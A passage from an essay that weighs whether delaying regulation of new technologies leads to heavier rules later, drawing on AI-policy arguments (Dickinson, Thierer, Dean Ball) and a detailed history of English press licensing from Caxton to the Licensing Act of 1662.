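The two views also imply different contents for a heavy law. If incumbents shaped the law, it would probably cap the number of firms, exempt existing ones, or let the trade enforce the rules itself. A legislature reacting to accumulated harm has less reason to include such provisions, although legislators in a hurry may copy them from an industry proposal.

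### Whether delay creates the interests

A defender of the delay view can accept most of this and reply that threats and incumbents take time to develop. In its first years a technology may have few users and no lobby. After twenty years without rules, some firms have grown rich and formed a trade association, and the government's critics have learned to use the technology and built a following. On this view, delay leads to heavy licensing because it gives firms the means to lobby for it and rulers a reason to want it. If so, a comparison that held threats and lobbying constant would hide the effect of delay, much as correcting for accumulated harm would.

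The economist Sam Peltzman, writing in ProMarket (2021), observes that industries often resist new regulation and then play a large part in shaping it. A powerful lobby may therefore cause a long delay as well as result from one. If so, long delays and strong incumbents would occur together even if delay had no effect on how strict the rules are.

Peltzman thinks Stigler's theory explains how regulation operates much better than how it begins or ends. In 1971 Peltzman was on the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, which wanted more competition in trucking and railways. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, blocked the plan because members feared the truckers and their union. As president a few years later, Ford made the same reform a top priority, and all of it became law within five years. The old system had become too expensive to keep because inflation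 was accelerating and the government was losing billions on a bankrupt railway it had taken over. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler’s Economic Theory of Regulation* raises the same difficulty of explaining why the rules that protected incumbents disappeared if incumbents are so powerful.

Peltzman's distinction is consistent with both views. Accumulated pressure may determine when a government acts, while organised interests determine what form the new rules take and how burdensome they are.

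Some evidence could help show whether heavy regulation results from delay or from the interests of rulers and firms. Delay can't have created incumbents who are older than the technology. Deazley notes that London's stationers had a guild by 1403, decades before anyone printed a book in England, and Coşgel and colleagues report that the scribes' guild of Paris held up the printing press for twenty years. Governments can also face threats that the technology didn't create, such as a war or a disputed succession. If a government facing such a threat imposes heavy licensing in a technology's first years, delay is not the cause. The delay view gains support if equally threatened governments impose such licensing only where harm has had time to accumulate.

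Petitions and drafts can show who asked for a law and whether they had organised before or during the permissive period. Petitioners' stated reasons are less reliable, because a trade seeking protection will also appeal to the public good. The Stationers did this when they petitioned Parliament in 1643, according to *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (2008).

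When a licensing regime lapses, the result may be more informative, because the rulers and the guild often stay in place. If heavy licensing returns within a year or two, before much new harm can build up, interests are the more likely cause. If it returns only after a long wait, and the threat and the lobbying have stayed about the same, the evidence favours delay as the cause.

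## The case for waiting

People who favour waiting agree that governments overreact to new technologies, but they expect the overreaction to come early, while the technology is still strange and frightening. They think a legislature that waits until those years have passed will usually need few new rules.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation by a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a detailed case for waiting. It describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it, and then pass laws to restrict it. The Catholic Church hailed printing as a "divine art", but required papal approval for new books after the Reformation had spread through print. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion". In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile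 delinquency, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings. Comics publishers then adopted a strict code of their own because they feared government regulation.

Dickinson's most detailed example is the elevator. A New York department store installed the first passenger elevator in 1857, then removed it because customers refused to ride it. As elevators spread, courts handled accidents under ordinary negligence law, which required builders and owners to take reasonable care. Legislatures still added detailed rules about ropes, brakes and operators. A 1901 Minnesota law required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, which Dickinson suggests pleased the operators' union.

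These examples show that new technologies often frighten people, but they are weaker evidence that the resulting laws were mistakes. Frayed ropes had caused many accidents, and Dickinson accepts that some of the fear was justified. Some of the statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which may be one reason elevators are so safe today. Minnesota's licence came 44 years after the first passenger elevator, so on timing alone it fits the delay view better.

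### Fear that fades without a law

In Dickinson's cycle, fear leads to legislation. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a 2023 paper by Grady and Castro for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that fear also fades by itself. Their "Tech Panic Cycle" has four stages. In the first, few people know about the technology and fear is low. In the second, critics, threatened industries and journalists raise the alarm, and politicians repeat it. In the third, fear peaks, then falls as people use the technology and see that most of the predicted harms haven't happened. In the fourth, everyone takes the technology for granted and the critics move on to other worries. Grady and Castro put generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music) in the second stage and advised governments not to pass laws aimed at it until the fourth.

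Advocates of waiting cite the history of books, recorded music and film. In 1916 the British Home Secretary, Herbert Samuel, blamed films for much of a rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, when he was Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that there would probably be more crime without the cinema. When the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records in 1942, a poll found that 73 percent of Americans wanted legal action against the union.

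Their dates make the advice hard to follow, however. They say alarm about the flood of printed books took hold around 1817 and faded in the early twentieth century, while alarm about recorded music lasted from about 1908 into the 1940s. A government that waited for the last stage might therefore wait for decades, and by then, if Collingridge was right, control would be slow and costly. They also leave out the period when England licensed the press, the most obvious case of fear leading to heavy rules.

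Fear can also lead lawmakers to require licensing before the fear has had time to fade. During a British scare about violent home videos in the 1980s, Parliament made it illegal to supply a video that the film classification board had not approved. Grady and Castro report that Britain later relaxed these rules and that many of the videos now look tame.

### Leaving new harms to general law

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that governments should allow new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and should deal with problems as they arise. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he describes as the belief that developers should first have to prove their inventions harmless. He does not rule out precaution, but wants a rigorous comparison of costs and benefits each time.

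The choice of default matters most when evidence is scarce. If nobody can tell whether a new model is dangerous, the precautionary rule keeps it in the laboratory, while Thierer's rule lets it go on sale.

Dickinson adds that general law already covers most of what can then go wrong. General law is mainly the common law, the rules judges built up case by case on matters such as negligence, fraud and defamation. It also includes broad statutes, such as the 1914 Act that bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices in the United States. Dickinson cites that Act to argue that fake countdown timers and hidden subscription boxes on websites need no new law.

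Defamation law could apply to chatbots, although they look like a harder case because no human being writes their sentences. ChatGPT, for example, once stated falsely that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. The law has never required the defendant to have written the words, and in a 1983 Georgia case a telephone company faced liability for a directory that printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". On the same reasoning, an AI company would be liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the company learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it when it could have corrected it.

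Dickinson admits that some cases are hard to decide under existing rules. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause could be the code, the training data or several systems interacting, and the injured person may be unable to prove that anyone was careless. Courts could presume carelessness in accidents that rarely happen without it, make manufacturers pay regardless of fault, or leave the victim to rely on insurance. Dickinson takes this range of options as a sign that the law is resilient. It also means that for some years neither companies nor victims would know which rule applied.

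### Learning and lock-in

Two arguments support all of these proposals. The first is that regulators learn by waiting. Dickinson takes this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and comes out only as they try things. Dickinson notes that after a century of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, so legislators can hardly expect to know the right rules for a technology only a few years old.

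Licensing can also make regulators' mistakes hard to detect. If the US Food and Drug Administration approves a harmful drug, the victims are visible and the agency takes the blame, but if it holds back a useful one, nobody can identify the patients the drug would have saved. Dickinson argues that this makes officials too cautious.

The other argument is that early rules tend to stay in place. Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at people who broke into government computers. Ten years later, Congress extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. After that, an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy was arguably breaking federal law. The Supreme Court did not narrow the Act until 2021.

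The example is weaker than it looks. Much of the Act's excess came from the 1996 amendment, so Congress was able to revise the law and chose to broaden it. The Act also penalizes conduct after it happens and does not require anyone to get a license. The example is good evidence that loose wording can do damage for decades, but it does not show that an early law must be burdensome.

The two arguments depend on each other. If legislators could easily correct a bad rule, they would lose little by starting early and amending it as they learned, and they would have no reason to wait if they had nothing to learn. Economists can put a value on the option to wait, which is highest when rules are hard to correct, legislators still have something to learn, and the harm in the meantime is small or reversible.

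The case for waiting and the delay view rest on much the same assumption, that legislatures are slow to act. That slowness could both let pressure build up before a law passes, as supporters of the delay view fear, and keep a bad law in place afterwards, as supporters of waiting fear.

### Dean Ball's position in 2025

The policy analyst Dean Ball applied these arguments to frontier models in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours in September 2025. Earlier that year he had worked at the White House for five months as the lead staff author of the American AI Action Plan. Ball thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans in general within twenty years, but he still considered most proposals to regulate it premature.

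Ball's main reason was that early rules set a direction for policy that is hard to reverse. For instance, nobody knew how future models would learn new skills on the job. They might simply work with far more text at once, in which case existing approaches to governing them would need little adjustment. Or they might keep changing in response to everything they encountered, which would create quite different risks. Ball did not want to write either assumption into law. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises the fear as tackling the wrong problem with the wrong tools through the wrong institutions.

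Ball also expected interest groups to take over any central AI regulator. He thought teachers, actors and therapists whose jobs were at risk would press it to protect them, and that it would neglect the catastrophic risks it was set up to deal with. He cited laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental health services.

But Ball allowed large exceptions. He supported early action against well-defined threats, and his model was the work to replace forms of encryption that quantum computers are expected to break. He put biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same category. He also favoured protection for whistleblowers, checks on people who order synthetic DNA, and requirements for AI companies to disclose how they measure and reduce serious risks, since these would be useful however the technology developed. He said in summary that governments "can do small things now"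 but not take big, ambitious steps.

He had already changed his mind about one law. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and in 2025 he supported its more modest successor, SB 53. In between, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which convinced him that the risks were closer than he had thought. Waiting should lead to this kind of learning. Ball added that the year's delay had done little harm, because no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. One year without a catastrophe is weak evidence, because even if the risk were 5 percent a year, 19 years in 20 would pass without one.

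Wiblin objected that governments can also learn by acting. If they pass modest rules early, they can see how the rules work and improve them every year. If they wait until the danger is plain, they may have no time to build anything. This is a good reply to the argument for waiting until more is known, but it works only if legislators actually amend the rules.

### Harms that courts cannot repair

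Supporters of waiting can argue that the prospect of a lawsuit makes companies careful in advance, in reply to the common objection that relying on courts means acting only after someone has been hurt. Ball calls liability a good way to govern a period of great uncertainty, partly because it does not require anyone to predict the technology.

That reply fails when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on a precaution that would be worth up to $100 billion to everyone else. Ball acknowledges this problem, gives oil spills as an example, and calls it the standard argument for regulation.

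Money would not undo a pandemic either. Ball mocks the idea that holding the terrorist legally responsible is enough: "I look forward to suing them." He thinks government is better placed than markets or courts to deal with unlikely catastrophes. Thierer's default allows the same exception if someone can make the case for it. Dickinson is stricter and concludes that legal responses "should come after the harm, not before the idea". But his AI examples are defamation, accidents and consumer deception, which courts handle every day, and his argument is much more convincing for those than for a harm that could kill millions at once.

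Histories of panic are also selective. They include novels, jazz and the cinema because the fears about them faded, and leave out radioactive drinks and car exhaust because those harms were real. A list of false alarms therefore can't show that alarms are usually false, just as a list of harsh laws can't show that delay causes them. Grady and Castro concede that some past worries were legitimate, including those about composers' rights over recordings of their work, but reply that waiting helps to separate real harms from imaginary ones. Waiting does help with this if the harm appears gradually and the early cases are small enough to learn from.

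### Whether pressure falls or rises

The panic account and the delay view lead to opposite predictions about how pressure for a law changes when a government waits to regulate. The pressure should fall as people get used to the technology if it comes mostly from unfamiliarity, but rise as harm accumulates if harm is the cause.

Both processes can happen at once. Suppose that fear of a new technology starts at 8 units and halves every five years, while anger at actual harm grows by half a unit a year:

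| Year | Fear of the new | Anger at harm | Total pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 15 | 1 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

Waiting seems to calm people down if we look only at the first five years, but it seems to do the opposite if we look only at the last ten. If the technology did a fifth as much harm, total pressure in year 15 would be only 2.5. Whether waiting is wise therefore depends largely on how harmful the technology is, and people disagree about that at the start.

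The best evidence would come from places that made no rules. After a government passes a law, public concern may fall because the law worked or because it reassured people, so the fall doesn't show that the fear would have faded anyway. The panic account would gain support if concern also fell in similar countries without a law, and the delay view would gain support if concern kept rising there, fastest where the measured harm was greatest.

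The timing of heavy laws also helps test whether panic or delay causes them. If panic does, they should be most common in the years just after a technology becomes popular and rarer as it ages. If delay does, the governments that wait longest should be the most likely to pass them.

The end of a licensing regime can help separate the effects of delay from those of interests. It also tests the idea that panic over a new technology drives demands for regulation, because fear of novelty can hardly explain a demand for new controls on a press that people have used for two hundred years.

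## Why England began licensing the press, 1476 to 1637

William Caxton set up England's first printing press at Westminster in 1476. Sixty-two years later, in 1538, Henry VIII banned the printing of any book in English without official permission. He acted during the Reformation, when he had reasons to control books that had little to do with how long people had been printing them. The long wait before broad licensing is therefore weaker evidence that delay leads to overcorrection than it may seem.

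Licensing was also older than the printing press. In 1407, only 23 years after the reformer John Wyclif died, an English church council alarmed by his followers' heresy banned the reading of new works of theology until university examiners and the archbishop had approved them. The stationers, who produced and sold hand-copied books, would then copy the approved text exactly, while the university kept the original in a chest. Harvey (2005), in *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies*, traces all later English press licensing to this scheme.

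### Encouragement, then protection for English printers

At first the government encouraged printing. When Parliament restricted foreign merchants in 1484, it exempted anyone who imported, sold, copied, bound or printed books. England had few skilled printers of its own, and about two thirds of the people in its book trade between 1476 and 1535 came from abroad. Before a campaign in France in 1492, Henry VII had the army's rules printed and gave a copy to every officer. A stationer named Philip Wrenn complained in the 1480s that printers had almost destroyed his occupation, but the trade remained largely unregulated until the 1520s.

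Parliament withdrew the exemption in 1534 on the grounds that Englishmen had learned to print as well as foreigners and that imports of bound books were putting English binders out of work. The Act banned the sale of books bound abroad and stopped foreigners from selling books retail, but it didn't require anyone to submit a text for approval. Harvey regards it as trade protection, and Cyprian Blagden, who wrote a history of the Stationers' Company, thought the stationers' guild had asked for it. The Act is easy to mistake for censorship because Parliament also made Henry VIII head of the English Church that year, and Siebert did see it as part of the state's growing control of printing.

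### The first licences

The Church demanded licensing in response to Martin Luther's writings. The Pope condemned them in 1520 and churchmen burned copies in London the next year, but the books kept arriving. In October 1524 Cuthbert Tunstall, the Bishop of London, told the city's booksellers to show newly imported books to a senior churchman before selling them. Two years later he summoned 31 booksellers and extended the order to anything new that they printed themselves. Anyone who disobeyed would be suspected of heresy. London therefore had a general licensing rule fifty years after Caxton set up his press, and several years before Henry VIII broke with the Pope.

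Earlier in 1526 the church authorities had admonished Thomas Berthelet for printing three works by Erasmus without submitting them first, although nobody alleged heresy. But Harvey finds only one recorded inquiry under Tunstall's second order, into a printer who admitted knowing about the order and ignoring it.

The Crown stepped in four years later. Sir Thomas More, the new Lord Chancellor, believed that his predecessor's laxness had let heresy spread. *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538* (Deazley, 2008) describes the two proclamations that followed in 1530. The first banned fifteen named works and gave their owners fifteen days to hand them over to a bishop. The second, which Henry issued on the advice of the clergy, banned more titles and required a bishop's approval for new English books about scripture. This approval requirement was narrower than Tunstall's order. Neither proclamation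 set a secular penalty, but the Church's penalties were severe. Richard Bayfield, arrested for breaking the second proclamation, was burned for heresy in December 1531. That same month, another ban was announced at Paul's Cross, a preacher's pulpit in London. The titles listed in *Heretical Books* (Letters and Papers, Foreign and Domestic, Henry VIII, 2021) are still mostly religious, such as *The Burying of the Mass*.

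Henry VIII broke with Rome in 1533 and 1534, after the Pope refused to annul his first marriage. Parliament then made it treason to call the king a heretic or a tyrant, in speech or in writing. The government seems to have worried far more about talk than about books. The historian Geoffrey Elton counted 347 treason charges over spoken words between 1535 and 1540, and only ten over written ones.

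The proclamation of November 1538 extended licensing to English books on every subject. The Privy Council (the king's inner advisers) or someone the king appointed had to examine each book before anyone printed it. A bishop could examine books of scripture instead, and nobody could import English books without a royal licence. In the preamble, Henry blamed "naughty printed books", both foreign and English, for spreading false opinions. He corrected the draft in his own hand. Elton thought the measure was forced on Thomas Cromwell, the king's chief minister, since Cromwell had promoted some of the reforming books himself. Printers gained nothing from the proclamation. Deazley points out that, unlike later controls, it had no connection with who owned the right to print a book.

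On paper, this was a heavy regime because it was broad and left much to the councillors' discretion. But the Privy Council had too much other work, and the historian David Loades found that it acted against printers only occasionally. Licensing delays apparently became a problem too, because in 1546 Henry ordered officials to decide on each book within two days.

### The relaxation of 1547

Henry died in January 1547. His son Edward VI was nine, and the Duke of Somerset, who governed for him, wanted to make England Protestant. The new government stopped requiring licences before publication, and according to Harvey the press was freer for the next two years than it would be again until 1640. Printing also grew quickly. *Developments in the English Printing Industry during the Edwardian Reformation, 1547-1553* attributes the growth partly to active sponsorship of some parts of the trade, so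 the government was helping its allies publish as well as relaxing its controls.

Rebellion broke out in 1549, and the Earl of Warwick overthrew Somerset. The Privy Council again required approval before printing and appointed three censors, and by 1551 the old controls were back. Warwick's government was also Protestant, but it had just come through a rebellion and a change of power, and it did not keep Somerset's policy on the press.

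The Catholic Queen Mary banned unlicensed printing within weeks of taking the throne in 1553. Many Protestant printers left for the Continent and sent books back to England. In June 1558 Mary threatened to execute under martial law anyone who possessed a heretical or treasonable book, but few printers or booksellers were punished.

### The Stationers' Company and its register

In 1557 Mary granted the stationers' guild a royal charter. Only its 97 named members, their successors and people with a royal grant could print in England, and the guild's officers could search any printer's or bookseller's premises in the country for illegal books. The monopoly was unusual, since London custom generally let a member of one guild practise another guild's trade.

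The guild had been asking for a charter since 1542. Henry VIII turned it down, perhaps because he thought the powers it wanted were too wide. He had ordered general licensing only four years earlier, so he would probably have agreed if he had thought the guild essential to censorship. Mary did say in the charter that she wanted a remedy for seditious and heretical books, and some historians take her at her word. Cyndia Clegg, a historian of press censorship in this period, is more sceptical. Elizabeth I confirmed the charter almost unchanged in 1559, keeping its commitment to Catholic doctrine while she was making England Protestant again. It's hard to believe either government cared much about that wording.

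The charter gave the Company no power to judge what a book said. The queen introduced controls on content in her Injunctions of 1559, a set of 53 instructions for the new Church of England. The injunction on printing, which Deazley (2008) sets out in *Commentary on the Elizabethan Injunctions 1559*, required a book of any kind in any language to be licensed by the queen, six privy councillors, the university chancellors or senior churchmen. A church commission would check pamphlets, plays and ballads. Secular works already used in universities and schools were exempt. The stated grievance was that greedy printers did not care what they printed, but the timing suggests the main purpose was to protect the new religious settlement.

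A publisher therefore needed two permissions, one for the contents and one from the trade. Suppose a London stationer wanted to publish a sermon in 1590:

1. He took the manuscript to one of the bishop's chaplains, who read it, asked for any cuts and signed it.
2. He carried it to Stationers' Hall, where the wardens checked the signature and added their own names.
3. The Company's clerk recorded his name, the title and the approval in the register, for a fee of sixpence.

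The register mattered to stationers because an entry gave a member the sole right to print that work for ever. He could sell the right or leave it to his heirs. Authors could not own the right because they were not members. From the start, the Company fined people who printed without its licence. In December 1557 Robert Caley paid a fine of four shillings for printing a book that the wardens had not licensed.

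The Company's licence did not protect a book from the government. Deazley mentions that the stationer John King got a licence from the Company for *A sacke full of newes* shortly before the Privy Council condemned it as a lewd play.

### The Star Chamber decrees

The decree of 1586 came from the Star Chamber, a royal court made up largely of privy councillors. By then the Pope had excommunicated Elizabeth, Catholic missionaries were working in secret, war with Spain was approaching, and radical Protestants were attacking her bishops in print.

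The book trade was also in revolt against royal monopolies. Elizabeth had granted a few favoured stationers exclusive rights to print the best-selling books, such as Bibles, prayer books and schoolbooks. According to Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008), printers complained in 1577 that ten or fewer people held these rights and about 175 suffered as a result. John Wolfe, a member of the Fishmongers' Company, began printing the protected titles anyway and said that anyone had the right to print any lawful book. The government jailed him in 1582. He then gave in, joined the Stationers' Company, received a share in one of the monopolies he had attacked, and later helped hunt for secret presses.

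Other printers continued to challenge the queen's grants. In February 1586 Robert Bourne argued in the Star Chamber that the grants were void and asked for a trial under the common law. The privileged stationers had let their wardens spend money on seeking a new law as early as 1584, and in May 1586 they petitioned the Privy Council to keep the grants. They argued that publishers would not pay for new books if rivals could copy them, and that heresy and treason would spread unless printing was limited to known men. The Star Chamber issued its decree in June, and Bourne never got his trial.

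The decree gave the stationers most of what they wanted, including control over who could print. It confined presses to London, apart from one each in Oxford and Cambridge, and banned new ones until the number of printers had fallen. It limited the number of apprentices, and anyone who broke the Company's own rules now faced punishment by the state. The owner of an illegal press could go to prison for a year, and the wardens could have the press sawn to pieces. The decree also benefited John Whitgift, the Archbishop of Canterbury. A lawyer named William Lambarde had proposed a licensing board of twelve, most of them laymen, but Whitgift persuaded Elizabeth to leave licensing to him and the Bishop of London, which gave the two bishops control over what people could print.

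In 1615 the master printers complained to the Star Chamber that there were too many presses, and the court limited their number. The limit didn't work for long, and in 1634 a church judge, Sir John Lambe, began reviewing the whole system after further complaints from the trade. The system had also failed and embarrassed the government when a chaplain licensed William Prynne's *Histrio-mastix*, an attack on the theatre, after reading only about sixty pages. The Star Chamber fined the chaplain £50 and had Prynne's ears cut off. *Censorship and the law* warns that Prynne's case features very prominently in later ideas about the period, so it may not be typical.

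The decree of 1637 was the strictest of the series. It assigned books to different licensers by subject, with law books going to judges, histories to the secretaries of state, and poetry and medicine to churchmen. Each licenser kept a copy so that nobody could alter the text afterwards, and reprints needed a new licence. The decree allowed only four makers of type and, outside the royal and university presses, twenty master printers, who each had to post a £300 bond. Anyone who set up an unauthorised press could be whipped through London. According to Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637*, Blagden had no doubt that the Stationers' Company promoted the decree. Another historian, Joseph Loewenstein, found that all but two of its provisions served the stationers' monopolies. The decree lasted until Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641.

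### How many books had a licence

These rules were much stricter on paper than in practice. The bibliographer W. W. Greg found only about fifty official licences among the 1,600 titles that stationers entered in the register from 1557 to 1571. Clegg's figures are similar for the 1560s, when 3 percent of entries recorded a licenser's approval, but the share rose to 7 percent in the 1570s and 42 percent in the 1580s.

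Many books also never reached the register. Greg estimated that stationers entered 60 to 70 percent of the books printed in London between 1576 and 1640. Harvey gives Clegg's figures for several individual years, and multiplying her two percentages gives the share of all printed books with a recorded approval:

| Year | Printed books entered in the register | Entries with official approval | Printed books with recorded approval |
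| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1584 | Under 25 percent | 24 percent | Under 6 percent |
| 1585 | Under 20 percent | 16 percent | About 3 percent |
| 1592 | 50 percent | About 67 percent | About 33 percent |
| 1596 | Under 40 percent | 40 percent | About 15 percent |

The decree of 1586 clearly increased approvals, which rose to 47 percent of entries the next year and 86 percent in 1590, helped by a panel of licensers that Whitgift appointed in 1588. Even while compliance was rising, a group of radical Protestants published the Marprelate tracts, which mocked the bishops, by moving a press from house to house for most of a year. Compliance soon fell again, and in the 1630s only about a third of printed books carried a licence.

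A missing record doesn't prove that a printer defied the law. The clerk may have failed to record an approval, or a stationer may not have thought a short pamphlet worth sixpence. McKenzie cautions in *Printing and publishing 1557–1700* that historians still lack a satisfactory model of the London trade's economics, which makes such choices hard to interpret. Clegg also found that 72 percent of the books approved in the 1560s were about religion or politics, and most of the rest were foreign works or translations. She infers that stationers thought only these kinds of book needed approval. If she is right, the rule they followed was much narrower than the written one, and so less of an overcorrection.

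When Elizabeth's government suppressed a book, it usually acted after publication, by issuing a proclamation against that title or prosecuting those responsible for sedition or treason. This suggests that the government had tools other than general licensing, though the punishments could be brutal. John Stubbs had his right hand cut off in 1579 for a pamphlet against the queen's proposed marriage, and William Carter was hanged, drawn and quartered in 1584 for printing a Catholic book. Such cases were rare. Clegg estimates that officials tried to suppress, or to punish the people behind, fewer than 1 percent of the books published between 1603 and 1625, though this figure can't include books that people were too frightened to write.

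### Neglect or threat

The authorities left printing alone for decades after Caxton because they liked it, then moved quickly once it carried ideas they feared. Tunstall's first order came four years after the Pope condemned Luther, and Henry's general licensing came four years after he became head of the Church. On this evidence, a new threat explains the timing of licensing better than a long build-up of harm.

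Threats to the ruler did not always lead to press controls. Richard III seized the throne in 1483 and put down a rebellion that autumn, yet a few months later his Parliament exempted the book trade from its restrictions. Henry VII faced rival claimants for much of his reign and also left printers alone. This was probably because both kings' rivals depended on armies rather than books. That explanation slightly supports the delay view, because the press became dangerous partly by growing. London had five printers in the early years of printing and 33 printers and booksellers by 1523.

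A defender of the delay view can also argue that an uncontrolled press helped to cause the crisis. Luther called printing a gift from God for spreading his teachings. The exemption of 1484 had made it easy to import books, and the 1534 Act refers to the "marvellous" number that had come in since. One London stationer had 1,500 copies of William Tyndale's English New Testament printed in Antwerp and brought 500 of them into England. The Bishop of Norwich said that no churchman had the power to stop such books.

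This argument is stronger for the Church's orders of the 1520s than for the proclamation of 1538. Cheap books helped to spread Luther's ideas in England, but stricter control of English presses could not have stopped printers in Antwerp. The import bans that began in 1524 did not stop the books either, and a ban in 1500 probably would not have worked better. Henry broke with Rome because he wanted a new wife and the Pope stood in the way, and he would have had the same quarrel if nobody in England had owned a press.

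The later rules are harder to explain by delay, because the governments that made them acted quickly. Licensing returned about two years after the relaxation of 1547, and Mary and Elizabeth each imposed their own controls within a year of taking the throne. However, these governments could copy their predecessors' rules, so restoring licensing was easier than creating it had been.

The evidence for the delay view is stronger in 1586. By Clegg's figures, only about 3 percent of printed books had a recorded approval both in the 1560s and in 1585, so Elizabeth's government had in effect been permissive for a quarter of a century before it cracked down. In the preambles to both its decrees, Star Chamber also blamed the failure of earlier rules. But by 1586 the government was in more danger and the stationers were lobbying hard, so the delay and interests views both predict a heavy decree. The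 details favour the interests view. The decree limited apprentices because the trade wanted it to, though the limits did nothing to stop heresy. The Company got its way by offering something the Crown needed, not through wealth, since it ranked only 56th of London's 63 companies in 1557.

Counting the forbidden books that circulated in England in the 1520s by where they were printed would help settle how much neglect contributed to the first licensing rules. If nearly all of them came from abroad, earlier licensing of English printers would have made little difference. Comparing England with places that controlled the press soon after it arrived would also help. If the Reformation brought equally heavy rules there, England's long wait probably did not matter much. If the rules there were lighter, the view that delay leads to overcorrection would have much better support than English history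 alone provides.

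## What followed when English licensing lapsed in 1641, 1679 and 1695

English licensing lapsed in 1641, 1679 and 1695. It returned within two years of the first lapse, six years after the second, and never after the third. These lapses are a better test of the delay claim than the first introduction of licensing, because the technology, the country and the guild stayed the same.

### The lapse of 1641

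Licensing first lapsed as a side effect of a quarrel about royal power. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in July 1641, and the 1637 decree lapsed because that court had enforced it. Civil war broke out the next year, and both sides wanted readers. A survey cited in Robertson's *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered* (2020) counted 64 periodicals in 1642, with 367 issues in total.

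Parliament soon wanted its own controls, but several minor orders on printing had little effect. In April 1643 the Stationers petitioned for something stronger. They argued both for regulating the press and for protecting their members' property in their books, according to *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643*. A handwritten note on a surviving copy of the petition, *To the High Court of Parliament*, attributes it to Henry Parker, a leading pamphleteer on Parliament's side.

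Parliament then passed the *Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing* on 14 June 1643. In the preamble, it complained that people had set up private presses "in corners" and were publishing so many seditious pamphlets that nobody could trace them all. It added that printers were pirating the Stationers' most profitable books, partly in revenge on members who had informed against them. The Stationers' petition had probably influenced the text, since piracy had nothing to do with religion or the war.

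The Ordinance banned printing or selling any book until a licenser chosen by Parliament had approved it and the Stationers had entered it in their register. The Company's wardens and Parliament's officers could break open doors, wreck illegal presses and arrest authors. *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers* lists twelve licensers just for books on divinity.

Licensing had therefore returned after 23 months. This quick return favours the interests view, although much harm can build up in two years of civil war.

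### Milton's "Areopagitica"

The poet John Milton attacked the Ordinance in *Areopagitica*, which he published without a licence in November 1644. In *Liberating the Press*, a University of Chicago master's thesis, Kazan (2023) calls *Areopagitica* the template for most English arguments against licensing over the next fifty years.

Milton argued that the Catholic Inquisition had invented licensing, a claim meant to embarrass a Protestant Parliament. He thought God had given people reason so that they could judge books for themselves, and that a learned person had to read heretical works as well as sound ones. He expected licensers to suppress good books through bad judgement, and he believed truth would defeat falsehood in an open contest. He also argued that licensing could not achieve its purpose, because a government that wanted to improve people's morals would have to regulate "all recreations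 and pastimes" too. He proposed that every book carry the names of its printer and author, or at least its printer, so that the courts could punish them if it did harm.

Milton did not extend this freedom to Catholic works, and he later served as a licenser himself. His pamphlet did not change the law. In December 1644 the Stationers reported him to the House of Lords as an author of scandalous books.

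In 1647, four years after the 1643 Ordinance, Parliament was still complaining about seditious pamphlets "daily printed" in London. That September, its *Ordinance against unlicensed or scandalous Pamphlets* set fixed penalties for unlicensed work. Authors faced a fine of forty shillings, or up to forty days in jail if they didn't pay. Printers faced half that and would lose their presses, while street hawkers would lose their stock and be whipped. Seditious or blasphemous contents could bring further punishment. England's republican governments passed more press laws after the king's execution in 1649, but stopped using a licenser shortly before the monarchy returned.

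### The Licensing Act of 1662

The return of Charles II in 1660 created another, partial gap in licensing, because laws made without a king's consent became void. Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) describes how the king suppressed particular books, appointed a Surveyor of the Press, and banned printed news except from one approved editor. But he lacked a general system for checking texts before publication. In 1662 he urged the Commons to hurry a licensing bill, saying the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had been a great cause of the late rebellion.

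That was an early version of the delay view, but the dates do not support it well. The quarrel between Charles I and Parliament was already far advanced when licensing lapsed in 1641, and Parliament restored licensing for most of the years that followed.

The Act divided books among licensers by subject. Senior judges examined books on law, the secretaries of state those on history and politics, and the Earl Marshal those on heraldry. The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London were responsible for books on religion, medicine, philosophy and the other arts and sciences. Printers could work only in London, York, Oxford and Cambridge. Messengers with a warrant from the king or a secretary of state could search for unlicensed books, but they needed a special warrant to search a peer's house. An earlier bill had failed because the Commons would not exempt peers from searches.

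In 1663 Charles made Roger L'Estrange his Surveyor of the Press. L'Estrange had won the post with a pamphlet arguing that the Stationers could not police their own trade. He pointed out that despite all the seditious books published since the king's return, the authorities had prosecuted only one bookseller and fined none. He licensed the books that fell outside the other licensers' categories and used informers to hunt for secret presses.

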